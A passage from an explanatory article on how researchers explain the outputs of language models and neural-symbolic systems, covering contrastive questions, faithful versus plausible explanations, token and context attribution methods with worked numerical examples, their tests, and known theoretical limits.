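# Explaining the Outputs of Large Language Models and Neural-Symbolic Systems

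## What it means to explain an output

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a vast amount of text, adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its predictions are good. Because they don't write the rules it follows, nobody can point to the line of code that led to a given answer. Explainability research looks for other ways to find out why a model produced a particular output. Neural-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit symbols that have a defined meaning, such as logical formulas, rules or programs. They pose the same problem because the network is as opaque as any other, even though anyone can read the symbolic part.

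### From a prompt to the next token

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which continued with "barking".

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Here each of the six words can count as one token. The model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The number of layers and the length of the vectors vary between models. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token position. An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one position.

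Each layer does two things. Its attention heads compute, for a given position, how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, collect information from them in those proportions, and add the result to the vector at the given position. Through this step, information about "dog" can reach the position of "from". A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds its result as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole step as a sum:

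vector after layer *l* = vector after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is a running total. In the formal account in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), its state at any layer equals the initial vector plus every update so far, and the parts of the network communicate only through it.

After the last layer, the next token depends directly on one vector only, the one at the final position ("from"). Attention never looks forward, so this is the only position with access to the entire prompt. The model multiplies that vector by a matrix and obtains a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

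probability of token *w* = exp(logit of *w*) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose the vocabulary held only "barking", "crying" and "walking", with logits of 3, 2 and 0. The probabilities would be about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. The model then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, unless the developer has set it to always take the most likely one. It appends the token to the text and starts again. An answer of several hundred words is therefore a chain of several hundred such choices, each of which becomes input to the next. Part of the reason for a particular output may be chance. In this example, the model would write "crying" about one time in four, and an explanation can account for that probability but not for why the random draw produced "crying" on a given occasion.

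Because the parts of the network only add to the residual stream, Ferrando and colleagues can split each logit into a separate contribution from every attention head and every feed-forward block. But networks rescale their vectors between steps, so these contributions sum exactly to the logit only if one treats the scale as a constant. The split also counts only direct contributions, so an early head that affects the output by changing a later layer's input may get a score near zero. Even an exact figure for what a head adds to the logit for "barking" doesn't show what the head was doing, so an observer could have every number in the network and still lack an explanation.

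### What the question asks for

Someone who asks why GPT-2 wrote "barking" may want to know whether the model would have written it without "dog", or without "stop", in the prompt. The usual answer is an attribution, a score for how much each word contributed. An experimenter can check it with an intervention, by changing the word, running the model again and comparing the outputs. Another person may want to know which training documents made "barking" likely after these words. An engineer may care about the internal computation, meaning which attention heads carried information about the dog to the last position and how the later layers used it.

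One can also ask the model why it gave an output, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before a final answer. The model produces these stated reasons token by token, like any other text, so they may explain the original output, but they are also outputs that need explaining.

A system with explicit rules can explain an output with a symbolic derivation, a record of which rules it applied to which facts. The classic example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established (a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism with a certain response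 to oxygen) and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the physician asks HOW the gram stain was established, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

All of these answers can be true of the same output, but none can replace another. A high score for "dog" is no evidence about which documents taught the model to connect dogs with barking, and a list of those documents does not explain the role of the attention heads.

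Even a question about the prompt alone is ambiguous until someone names an alternative. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of relevant work in philosophy and psychology, reports that people who ask "why P?" generally mean "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. In his example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain both actions equally well. Contrastive questions also tend to be easier to answer. To explain why a program labeled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", one can simply point to the six legs, although having six legs is far from sufficient to make something a beetle.

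Softmax provides another reason to ask why a model predicted one token rather than another. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so the rest of the vocabulary cancels out, as does anything that raises both logits equally. In the dog prompt, "from" favors verbs ending in "-ing", which helps "barking", "crying" and "walking" alike. Yin and Neubig found that ordinary attribution often gave the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That correctly explains why the model predicted an "-ing" verb, but few people would ask that question. When they asked why the model predicted "barking" and not "crying", the highest score moved to "dog". With "walking" as the foil, it moved to "stop".

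In a test of whether these explanations help people, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt with two candidate tokens and had to say which one GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 percent of the time with no explanation, 64.0 percent with one common form of attribution and 65.6 percent with its contrastive version. The gain was small, and when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students' accuracy stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

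Miller cites two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that there isn't always a foil, because some people ask out of curiosity how a fact came about and want the full causal story. Identifying the foil is also difficult in practice, because people often leave it unstated and a language model has tens of thousands of candidates at every token. The choice of foil changes the answer.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

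*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which correctly describe the process that produced the output. Much later work relies on this formulation. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. For example, most readers would accept that GPT-2 wrote "barking" because dogs bark, but that may not describe what happened inside GPT-2.

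A convincing explanation can be false because the reader has nothing to check it against. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Readers can judge only whether the explanation resembles a sensible way of reaching the answer, and the network may have reached it in some other way. Developers can make this problem worse by training a system on explanations that people wrote, because this rewards text that sounds like a human reason regardless of what the network did. Miller reports findings that people are also biased toward trusting explanations with fewer causes. He notes that a designer who wants to win a user's trust may do better with a convincing but less likely explanation than with the true one.

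An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words as the supposed reasons for its answers, but picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the first kind of answer and distrust the second, so they make better decisions even though every explanation is false. The harm is easier to see in their other example, where a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual grounds. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

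Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings as a test of faithfulness. They also rule out comparison with what people consider the right reasons, since a wrong output needs a faithful explanation as much as a correct one does. The tests they found in the literature rest on questionable assumptions. Some assume that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is at fault. This is not true of programs in general, since two sorting routines can return identical lists by different steps. Other tests assume that a model treats similar inputs in similar ways. Tests that erase the highest-scoring words and check whether the output changes assume that words contribute independently, which is false even for a simple phrase like "not bad".

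These tests are more useful for refuting a method than for confirming one. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will find some input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and identify the models, tasks and inputs for which a method is faithful enough to use. That seems right, though they leave how to measure those degrees to future work.

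### Systems that combine networks and symbols

The steps of a symbolic component can be read, but how much this helps explain an output depends on what the symbols do. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, which covers work up to mid-2026, counts a system as neurosymbolic only if it contains explicit symbols with defined operations and those operations take part in training or in computing the answer. A model that writes a database query qualifies if the database executes the query, but a model that looks up a web page and paraphrases it does not.

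In one common arrangement, a language model translates a question into formulas or a program and calls a solver, which derives the answer by fixed rules. The derivation faithfully explains how the solver got from the formulas to the answer, but not why the language model wrote those formulas. If the translation was wrong, the derivation is still valid, but it applies to a different problem from the one in the question.

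In other systems, a network outputs symbols as an intermediate step. For example, it might take images of two handwritten digits and output "3" and "5", which an ordinary program then adds. The doubt here concerns symbol grounding, the link between a symbol and what it stands for in the input. Some systems give correct answers and satisfy all their rules even though their symbols have unintended meanings, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

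Researchers can also leave a trained network unchanged and fit a symbolic description to it, such as a decision tree that imitates its outputs. The tree is a surrogate model, a simpler model that people can read in place of the original. By the strict definition of Mättas and colleagues, this does not make the network neurosymbolic, since the tree plays no part in the computation. The method still belongs here because people read the tree as an explanation. However, the tree may agree with the network on every input tested and still reach its answers differently. The practice is widespread. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation from 2017 to mid-2025 and classed about 29 percent as extraction of symbolic knowledge from networks, 26 percent as injection of it into them and 45 percent as hybrids.

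Researchers have read explanations from a program's symbols since the field began. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's developers, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that printed the current rule to help with debugging, and by the mid-1970s Randall Davis had turned it into the WHY and HOW questions. The answers described the program's actual steps, because MYCIN kept a record of the rules it tried. They could not tell a physician why a rule was medically sound because, according to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the rules left out the underlying knowledge of disease. Neural networks had no such rules to print, so LIME (2016) fitted a small surrogate model to a network's behavior around a single input, and SHAP (2017) divided the output among the inputs with Shapley values, a formula from game theory. Both methods need only the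 ability to vary the input and observe the output. Language models have a far larger set of possible outputs and, unlike earlier networks, can give a fluent account of their own reasoning on request. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) caution in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it remains unclear whether such accounts match the way the models reach their answers.

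## Attributing an output to the words of the prompt

To score the words of a prompt, an analyst must first choose a number to represent the output token, such as its logit, its log probability, or the difference between its logit and a rival token's. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, point out that attributing a single logit misses anything that makes a token more likely only by suppressing its rivals. Below, f(x) is the chosen number for the prompt x.

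### Removing words

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one token and runs the model again:

score of token *i* = f(x) − f(x without *i*)

A prompt of *n* tokens needs *n* + 1 runs. The method fails when words are redundant. If a prompt mentions Paris twice and either mention is enough for the answer, removing one changes nothing, so both get a score near zero.

Shapley values deal with redundancy by considering every subset of the words. Let v(S) be the output when only the words in set S are present. The score for word *i* is the change it makes when it joins the words already there, averaged over all the orders in which the words could arrive:

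score of *i* = sum over sets S without *i* of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a text, with positive numbers for praise. It outputs 0 for an empty text, −0.2 for "not", 1 for "good" and −0.8 for "not good". Adding "good" to the empty text raises the output by 1, while adding it to "not" lowers the output by 0.6. The Shapley value of "good" in "not good" is the average of these two changes, +0.2. Leave-one-out uses only the second change, so it gives "good" a value of −0.6.

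Both scores for "good" are correct. Leave-one-out measures the effect of "good" in a text that already contains "not", while the Shapley value averages its effect over texts with and without "not". Someone who confuses the two might see +0.2 and expect the rating to fall if the writer deleted "good", but it would rise from −0.8 to −0.2. Shapley values do, however, always sum to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one. Here "good" gets +0.2 and "not" gets −1.0, which sum to −0.8. The leave-one-out scores are −0.6 and −1.8, which sum to −2.4.

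Exact Shapley values take too much computation for most prompts, since 20 words already have more than a million subsets. SHAP therefore estimates them from a sample of subsets. A more basic problem for both methods is that a language model has no setting for "this word is absent". An analyst can delete the token, replace it with a placeholder or set its vector to zero, and each choice may produce a different v(S).

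Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deletion by averaging over everything that could have stood in the same place:

score of *i* = log P(response | prompt) − log Σ P(response | prompt with *w* at *i*) × P(*w* at *i* | rest of prompt)

The sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary. The last factor depends on the words on both sides, so a language model, which predicts only from left to right, does not supply it directly. The method computes it from the model's next-token probabilities with Bayes' rule. This gives a likely substitute more weight than an absurd one, but summing over tens of thousands of tokens takes a lot of computation.

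Attribution methods that use the model's probabilities can't be applied to many commercial services, which do not provide them. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbors in meaning and samples many answers to both versions of the prompt, because two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance. It then tests whether answers differ more between the two prompts than within one. In one example, a model's legal advice depended on the name of the person in the question, which should have been irrelevant. The test measures the effect of replacing a word with a similar one, which may be quite different from what the word's presence contributes.

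### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one nudges an input. For a language model, an analyst can compute how f changes with each number in a token's vector. Gradient times input multiplies these rates by the numbers themselves and adds up the results:

score of *i* = sum over dimensions *k* of x(i,k) × ∂f/∂x(i,k)

One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores for all tokens. To compare these scores with removal, let *a* and *b* scale "not" and "good" from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The function f = −0.2*a* + *b* − 1.6*ab* reproduces all four outputs in the example. At *a* = *b* = 1, its slope in *b* is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which equals the leave-one-out score for "good".

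They agree because this function is linear in each dial. Neural networks generally aren't linear, so the slope at one point may be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) give the example of log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth function whose gradient is close to zero when z is far below zero. A large enough increase in z still changes the output.

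Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a prompt of zero vectors, to the real prompt:

score of *i* = (x(i) − x′(i)) × average of ∂f/∂x(i) at the points x′ + t(x − x′), for t from 0 to 1

As with gradient times input, one adds the results over the dimensions of the token's vector. In the example, the slope in *b* at stage t is 1 − 1.6t, which averages to +0.2, the same as the Shapley value of *b*. They match because averaging slopes along the diagonal of such a dial function is one way to compute Shapley values. In a real network the path runs through faded versions of the word vectors instead of through texts with words missing, so integrated gradients and Shapley values generally differ. Both sum to f(x) − f(x′). But Pramanik and colleagues note that integrated gradients depend heavily on the choice of baseline and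 path, and for text no choice is obviously right, since neither a zero vector nor a half-faded "good" is a word.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. According to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), researchers first designed it to find which pixels mattered to an image classifier. For a neuron that adds up weighted inputs, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it put in. If a neuron's value of 5 came from contributions of 3 and 2, and it holds relevance 10, its inputs receive 6 and 4. In general:

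relevance of input *i* = sum over neurons *j* of (contribution of *i* to *j* ÷ value of *j*) × relevance of *j*

Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The guiding principle is conservation, which *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes as keeping the total in every layer equal to the output logit.

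Attention makes this harder. It multiplies attention weights by value vectors (the information collected from each position), and both factors depend on the prompt. It also computes the weights with a softmax, which is not a sum of contributions. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules for these steps. In one dimension, let the output be o = Σ a(i)v(i), where a(i) is the weight and v(i) the value at position *i*. The rule for products splits each term's relevance evenly between its two factors:

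relevance of a(i) = relevance of v(i) = ½ × [a(i)v(i) ÷ o] × relevance of o

The softmax rule comes from replacing the softmax with a straight-line approximation around the actual scores. If s(i) is the raw score behind the weight a(i), then:

relevance of s(i) = s(i) × [relevance of a(i) − a(i) × total relevance of all the weights]

Relevance passes unchanged through normalization steps and through functions that act on one number at a time.

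If two attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and their values are 4 and 2, the output is 3.5. Suppose its relevance is also 3.5. The first term contributes 3, so its weight and value get 1.5 each. The second contributes 0.5, so its weight and value get 0.25 each. The two weights therefore get 1.75 in total. Raw scores of about 1.1 and 0 would produce these weights, and the softmax rule assigns those raw scores relevance of about 0.21 and 0. The other 1.54 goes to a constant in the approximation that belongs to no word, so relevance is not conserved. Jantsch and colleagues, whose own method uses the same kind of approximation, measured a loss of about 2.3 percent per layer on 200 prompts. At the input, their relevance scores no longer summed closely to the logit, although they came closer than gradient times input did.

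Splitting products in half is also a convention. In the dial example, it divides the −1.6*ab* term into −0.8 for each word, so "good" gets +0.2, which agrees with the Shapley value. With three factors, the result depends on how a program groups them, since (*ab*)*c* gives *c* half of the relevance and *a*(*bc*) gives it a quarter. When Jantsch and colleagues varied the corresponding shares in their method, word scores were best when roughly 50 to 70 percent was assigned to the path that carries content.

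Despite the extra rules, LRP takes little compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which takes a single backward pass to compute. Older LRP results may not be comparable, because early versions for transformers did not pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks.

### The dispute over attention weights

Reading attention weights is easier than using the methods above because the model already computes them, and they look like a distribution of importance over words. Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in 2019. According to Shilpika and colleagues' summary of the debate, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, and that quite different weights could yield similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the value of attention as an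 explanation depends on what one means by an explanation and how one tests it.

There are good reasons to doubt that raw attention weights show how much each word matters. A head multiplies each weight by a vector before adding the result, so a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes very little. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "dog" also contains information from earlier words, so attention to that position is partly attention to those words. The weights also leave out what the feed-forward networks do. Models often put a lot of weight on the marker at the start of the text, whatever the text is about. Attention weights may still be useful for finding important words, and in some recent tests they did better than the gradient methods.

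### Testing the scores

A deletion test removes the words with the highest scores and checks whether the output changes a lot. A sufficiency test keeps only those words and checks whether the output stays the same. Jantsch and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by setting word vectors to zero and tracking the probability of the correct next token. The table shows a combined score, and higher is better. The score is the sufficiency result minus the deletion result, both summarized over different numbers of words.

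| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient alone | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, average | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

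The plain gradient did worse than random scores on two of the three tasks, and gradient times input barely beat them on two. Average attention beat integrated gradients on all three. The last row is Jantsch and colleagues' own method. Their comparison did not include AttnLRP. Performance also varied greatly by task. Every established method did poorly on film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words, whereas the answer to a question about a passage is often in one place.

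An infidelity test checks the size of the scores as well as their order. It treats the scores as a prediction, so that removing some words should lower the output by the sum of their scores:

infidelity = average over removals of (predicted drop − actual drop)²

For "not good", leave-one-out predicts the effect of removing either word exactly but is off by 1.6 when both words are removed. Shapley values predict the double removal exactly but are off by 0.8 for each single removal. Averaged over all three removals, infidelity is about 0.43 for Shapley values and 0.85 for leave-one-out. On single removals alone, leave-one-out has the lower infidelity, at zero. Which method scores better therefore depends on which removals the test's designer chose.

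All of these tests feed the model inputs unlike anything in its training. A prompt with six words missing is not normal English, so the output may change because the text is broken rather than because the missing words mattered. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a gentler test that rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to its score, instead of removing the top words outright. They found that a method can do well on sufficiency by giving every word 0.9, which keeps nine tenths of the prompt, even though those scores carry no information. Their correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. With this correction, no method was best overall at sufficiency on Llama and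 Mistral models. The comparison is fairer, but the inputs still contain zero vectors in place of some words.

### Attributing mistakes on benchmarks

Most tests of attribution use short prompts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied AttnLRP to errors on standard benchmarks, where a prompt can run to thousands of tokens. They adopted Yin and Neubig's contrastive question and attributed the difference between the logits of the wrong token the model wrote and a right one it could have written:

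difference = logit(wrong) − logit(right) = h · (u(wrong) − u(right))

The vector h is the final vector at the last position, and each u is its token's column in the output matrix. Words with positive scores pushed the model toward the error, and words with negative scores pushed it toward the correct token.

To find the wrong token, four stronger language models each proposed the first point where the answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed. Substituting the right token at that point had to put the model back on a correct path. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the right token's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

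| Benchmark | Model that failed | Failures | Share with a clean pair | Average input length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 (tasks for agents) | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus (writing code) | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Most failures thus never reached the attribution stage. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds dropped out because the team found no single replacement token that fixed the answer. On EvalPlus, 43.3 percent had no identifiable first wrong token. The strict requirement makes the remaining cases easier to interpret, but it also selects mistakes that one token can fix, so it mostly excludes errors that build up gradually or reflect something the model cannot do at all. The team also tested only models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer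 because of limited computing power.

In one IFEval case, the prompt asked for a trip itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma where "and" would have been acceptable. The heatmap, which colors each prompt word by its score, showed that the word "commas" had not made the comma less likely. In the larger Qwen3-4B, it clearly had. In a coding case, the small model had to list the even digits between two numbers that might come in either order. It started its loop at the first number instead of the smaller one, and the heatmap showed that an irrelevant "(a" earlier in the prompt had strongly influenced this choice.

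Heatmaps alone revealed a pattern of this kind in most of the clean cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word, as with "commas". Where the heatmap showed no such pattern, the team built a graph that traced relevance from layer to layer, using whole activations as nodes rather than learned features. In one such case, the model should have opened its answer with a double angle bracket but wrote "First". Both tokens had strong support in the prompt. At layer 16, the relevance of the bracket jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First", but contributions in layers 18, 20 and 23 put "First" ahead again by a final margin of 5.25. The graph locates the error in those later layers but doesn't explain why they favored "First".

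Many errors on MATH stayed unexplained after both steps. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the 20th power, which is about 1.415. It had written that the value is about 1.4, then chose "0" as the next digit instead of "1". The mistake lies in a calculation inside the network, and no word in the prompt accounts for it. The graphs add up all the numbers in an activation into one relevance score, which hides any arithmetic among them. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons but leave this to later work. For another error, the graph showed that the wrong token drew its support mainly from the start-of-text marker and internal biases, with little from the reasoning written so far.

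The reliability of these readings depends partly on the annotators. Two annotators judged whether each attribution explained its case. Before discussing their categories, they agreed on 71.4 percent of cases on IFEval, 50.0 percent on MATH and 47.4 percent on EvalPlus. After they aligned their definitions, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88.2 percent. The choice of right token seems to matter less. Across 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten words that pushed most strongly toward the error stayed in the top ten when another plausible right token was used.

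The team also masked the highest-scoring words in 60 failures until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 words with AttnLRP and 2.0 with an older LRP variant, and both worked every time. The plain gradient took 3.7 words and worked in 96.7 percent of cases. The model seems to prefer the wrong token because of the top-scoring words. But the comparison had no random baseline, and a model that stops preferring the wrong token may still not write the right one.

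Tan and colleagues also found that larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the IFEval errors that Qwen3-0.6B had made, with more negative word scores overall. They found a similar shift across training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, with the largest change early in fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that the larger models improve for the right reasons. Part of the result follows from the method, however, because LRP starts from the logit difference, which is negative once the model prefers the right token. A more informative result is that words stating the instruction did not push toward the right token in the smallest model but clearly did in the larger ones.

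Most answers are also longer than one token. The usual way to attribute a longer answer is to add up the prompt scores of all its tokens, but this ignores influence that passes through text the model has already written. Suppose a model must add the price of 2 pens at 3 dollars each to 4 dollars of postage. It writes "6" for the pens and then "10" for the total. The "10" may depend directly on "6" and "4", but on "2" and "3" only through "6". Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, therefore pass scores back through the intermediate tokens. If "10" draws 60 percent of its score from "6" and 40 percent from "4", and "6" draws equally on "2" and "3", then "2" and "3" get 30 percent each. This improved faithfulness scores by up to 40 percent on average in their tests of Llama and Qwen models. They set negative scores to zero to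 keep the calculation stable, so the method cannot show words that made the answer less likely, such as "commas" in Tan and colleagues' example.

### What the scores cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. The result applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores sum to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The result also assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition neural networks easily meet.

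A case with one input shows how such a failure can arise. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. Model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's climbs from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 for both models. But a small increase in the input would raise A's output and, if its trend continues, lower B's. Any rule that predicts the direction of this change from the score will therefore be right about one model and wrong about the other. Adding more inputs doesn't help if they contribute separate terms, since integrated gradients and SHAP score each term on its own. The richness assumption matters because it includes both A and B in the class, whereas if every model were a straight line, the score would equal the slope.

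The theorem covers several common uses of attribution, including describing how a model behaves near a given input, finding features it should not rely on, and telling people what to change to get a different decision. It shows that the methods can fail but does not establish how often they fail on trained language models. The theorem as stated does not apply to leave-one-out scores, which are not complete, or to AttnLRP, which loses relevance in the softmax, but this is not evidence that either method supports these inferences.

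*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for inputs that carry nearly the same information. Equally accurate models may rely on different inputs in this case, so no single ranking of all the inputs can be faithful to every model. This matters for learning about the task from a model's scores, but is less of a problem for explaining one fixed model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly to test it directly, which can outperform many complex attribution methods. To learn whether the ban on commas affected the itinerary, one would write several natural versions of the request with and without the ban, and count the commas in the resulting itineraries. Attribution can still help to choose which words to vary, especially in a 12,000-token prompt, where trying each one would take too long.

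## Attributing an output to documents and training data

A long prompt often consists mostly of documents that a user pasted in or a search tool retrieved. Someone checking the answer wants to know which document or sentence it came from more than which single words influenced it. The model may also have answered from what it learned in training, in which case the source isn't in the prompt.

### Removing parts of the context

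Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, start from a response that the model has already written. They split the documents into sources, usually sentences, and decide at random whether to keep or delete each one, with even odds. They then run the model on what is left and record the probability *p* that it gives to the original response. After repeating this at least 32 times, they fit a linear surrogate model to the results:

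predicted log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + sum over sources *i* of w(i) × v(i)

Here v(i) is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if not, and the weight w(i) is the source's attribution score. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

In one example, ContextCite ran only 32 deletions on a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are more unknowns than observations, so ContextCite uses LASSO, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. LASSO works when few sentences matter, and the number of runs needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of sentences. In this example, two sentences accounted for most of the response, and deleting both had about the same effect as the two single deletions added together, as a linear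 model requires.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues score attribution methods in two ways. The first is a deletion test, which measures how much the response's log probability drops when sources are removed. The second, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), uses new random deletions. It adds up the scores of the sources that remain after each deletion, then computes the rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities across all the deletions. An LDS of 1 means that the sums put the deletions in the right order, even if they don't predict the size of the differences in probability.

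In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) measured an LDS between 0.87 and 0.97 for ContextCite with Llama 3 8B on three datasets, and between 0.77 and 0.90 with Qwen3-32B. They point out that LDS favors ContextCite because both rely on random deletions. Similarly, the drop after deleting one source favors methods based on leave-one-out. One of these methods, AttriBoT, beat ContextCite on that measure on all three datasets with Qwen3-8B.

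Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the second sentence is deleted, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. ContextCite can also miss influence that passes through text the model has already written.

### Estimating every deletion with fewer runs

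Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the leave-one-out result for every source with a number of model calls that does not depend on how many sources there are. They give each source a dial from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted), which gradually masks the attention it receives. They then expand the output around the full prompt as a Taylor series:

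output = output for full prompt + first-order terms + second-order terms + ...

One backward pass gives all the first-order terms, which are the slopes for each dial. There are too many higher-order terms to compute, since *n* sources have *n*² coefficients of order two and *n*³ of order three. Instead, the algorithm moves all the dials at once in a random direction and measures how the slopes change. To estimate a source's own second-order term, it multiplies the change in that source's slope by the source's random movement (strictly, by its complex conjugate, since the directions are complex). It repeats this over many random directions so that the other sources' contributions average out. It then deletes the sources with the noisiest estimates one at a time to get exact results for them.

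For an error of ε, the number of calls is proportional to √log(1/ε) ÷ ε. Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm limited to the same kind of queries can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The accuracy guarantee depends on a stability assumption, which says that the coefficients shrink quickly at higher orders:

combined size of the order-*r* coefficients ≤ α ÷ 4^r

The error is ε times α, so the method keeps its advantage on long prompts only if α stays small as the prompt grows.

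Their experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and 12 short passages, one of which said that a coating turns blue when heated. They computed the exact effect of deleting that passage and sketched the other 11. The estimated coefficients shrank over the four orders they measured, which is consistent with stability. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that deleting all 12 passages directly might have been faster. It is not yet known whether the coefficients also shrink in prompts with thousands of sources, where saving computation would matter. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's internals.

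### Documents that repeat each other

Even exact leave-one-out scores would mislead people when sources are redundant. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.1 with neither document and 0.9 with either or both. Leave-one-out gives each document a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The Shapley value averages each document's contribution over both orders in which the documents can be added. The first document added raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.4.

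Neither score describes the situation fully. The zeros hide the fact that the documents together raise the probability by 0.8, and the 0.4 wrongly suggests that deleting one of them would matter. A linear surrogate has the same difficulty. If one fits it equally to all four combinations and leaves out the LASSO penalty, each document gets a weight of about 2.2 in log-odds, which leads to these predictions:

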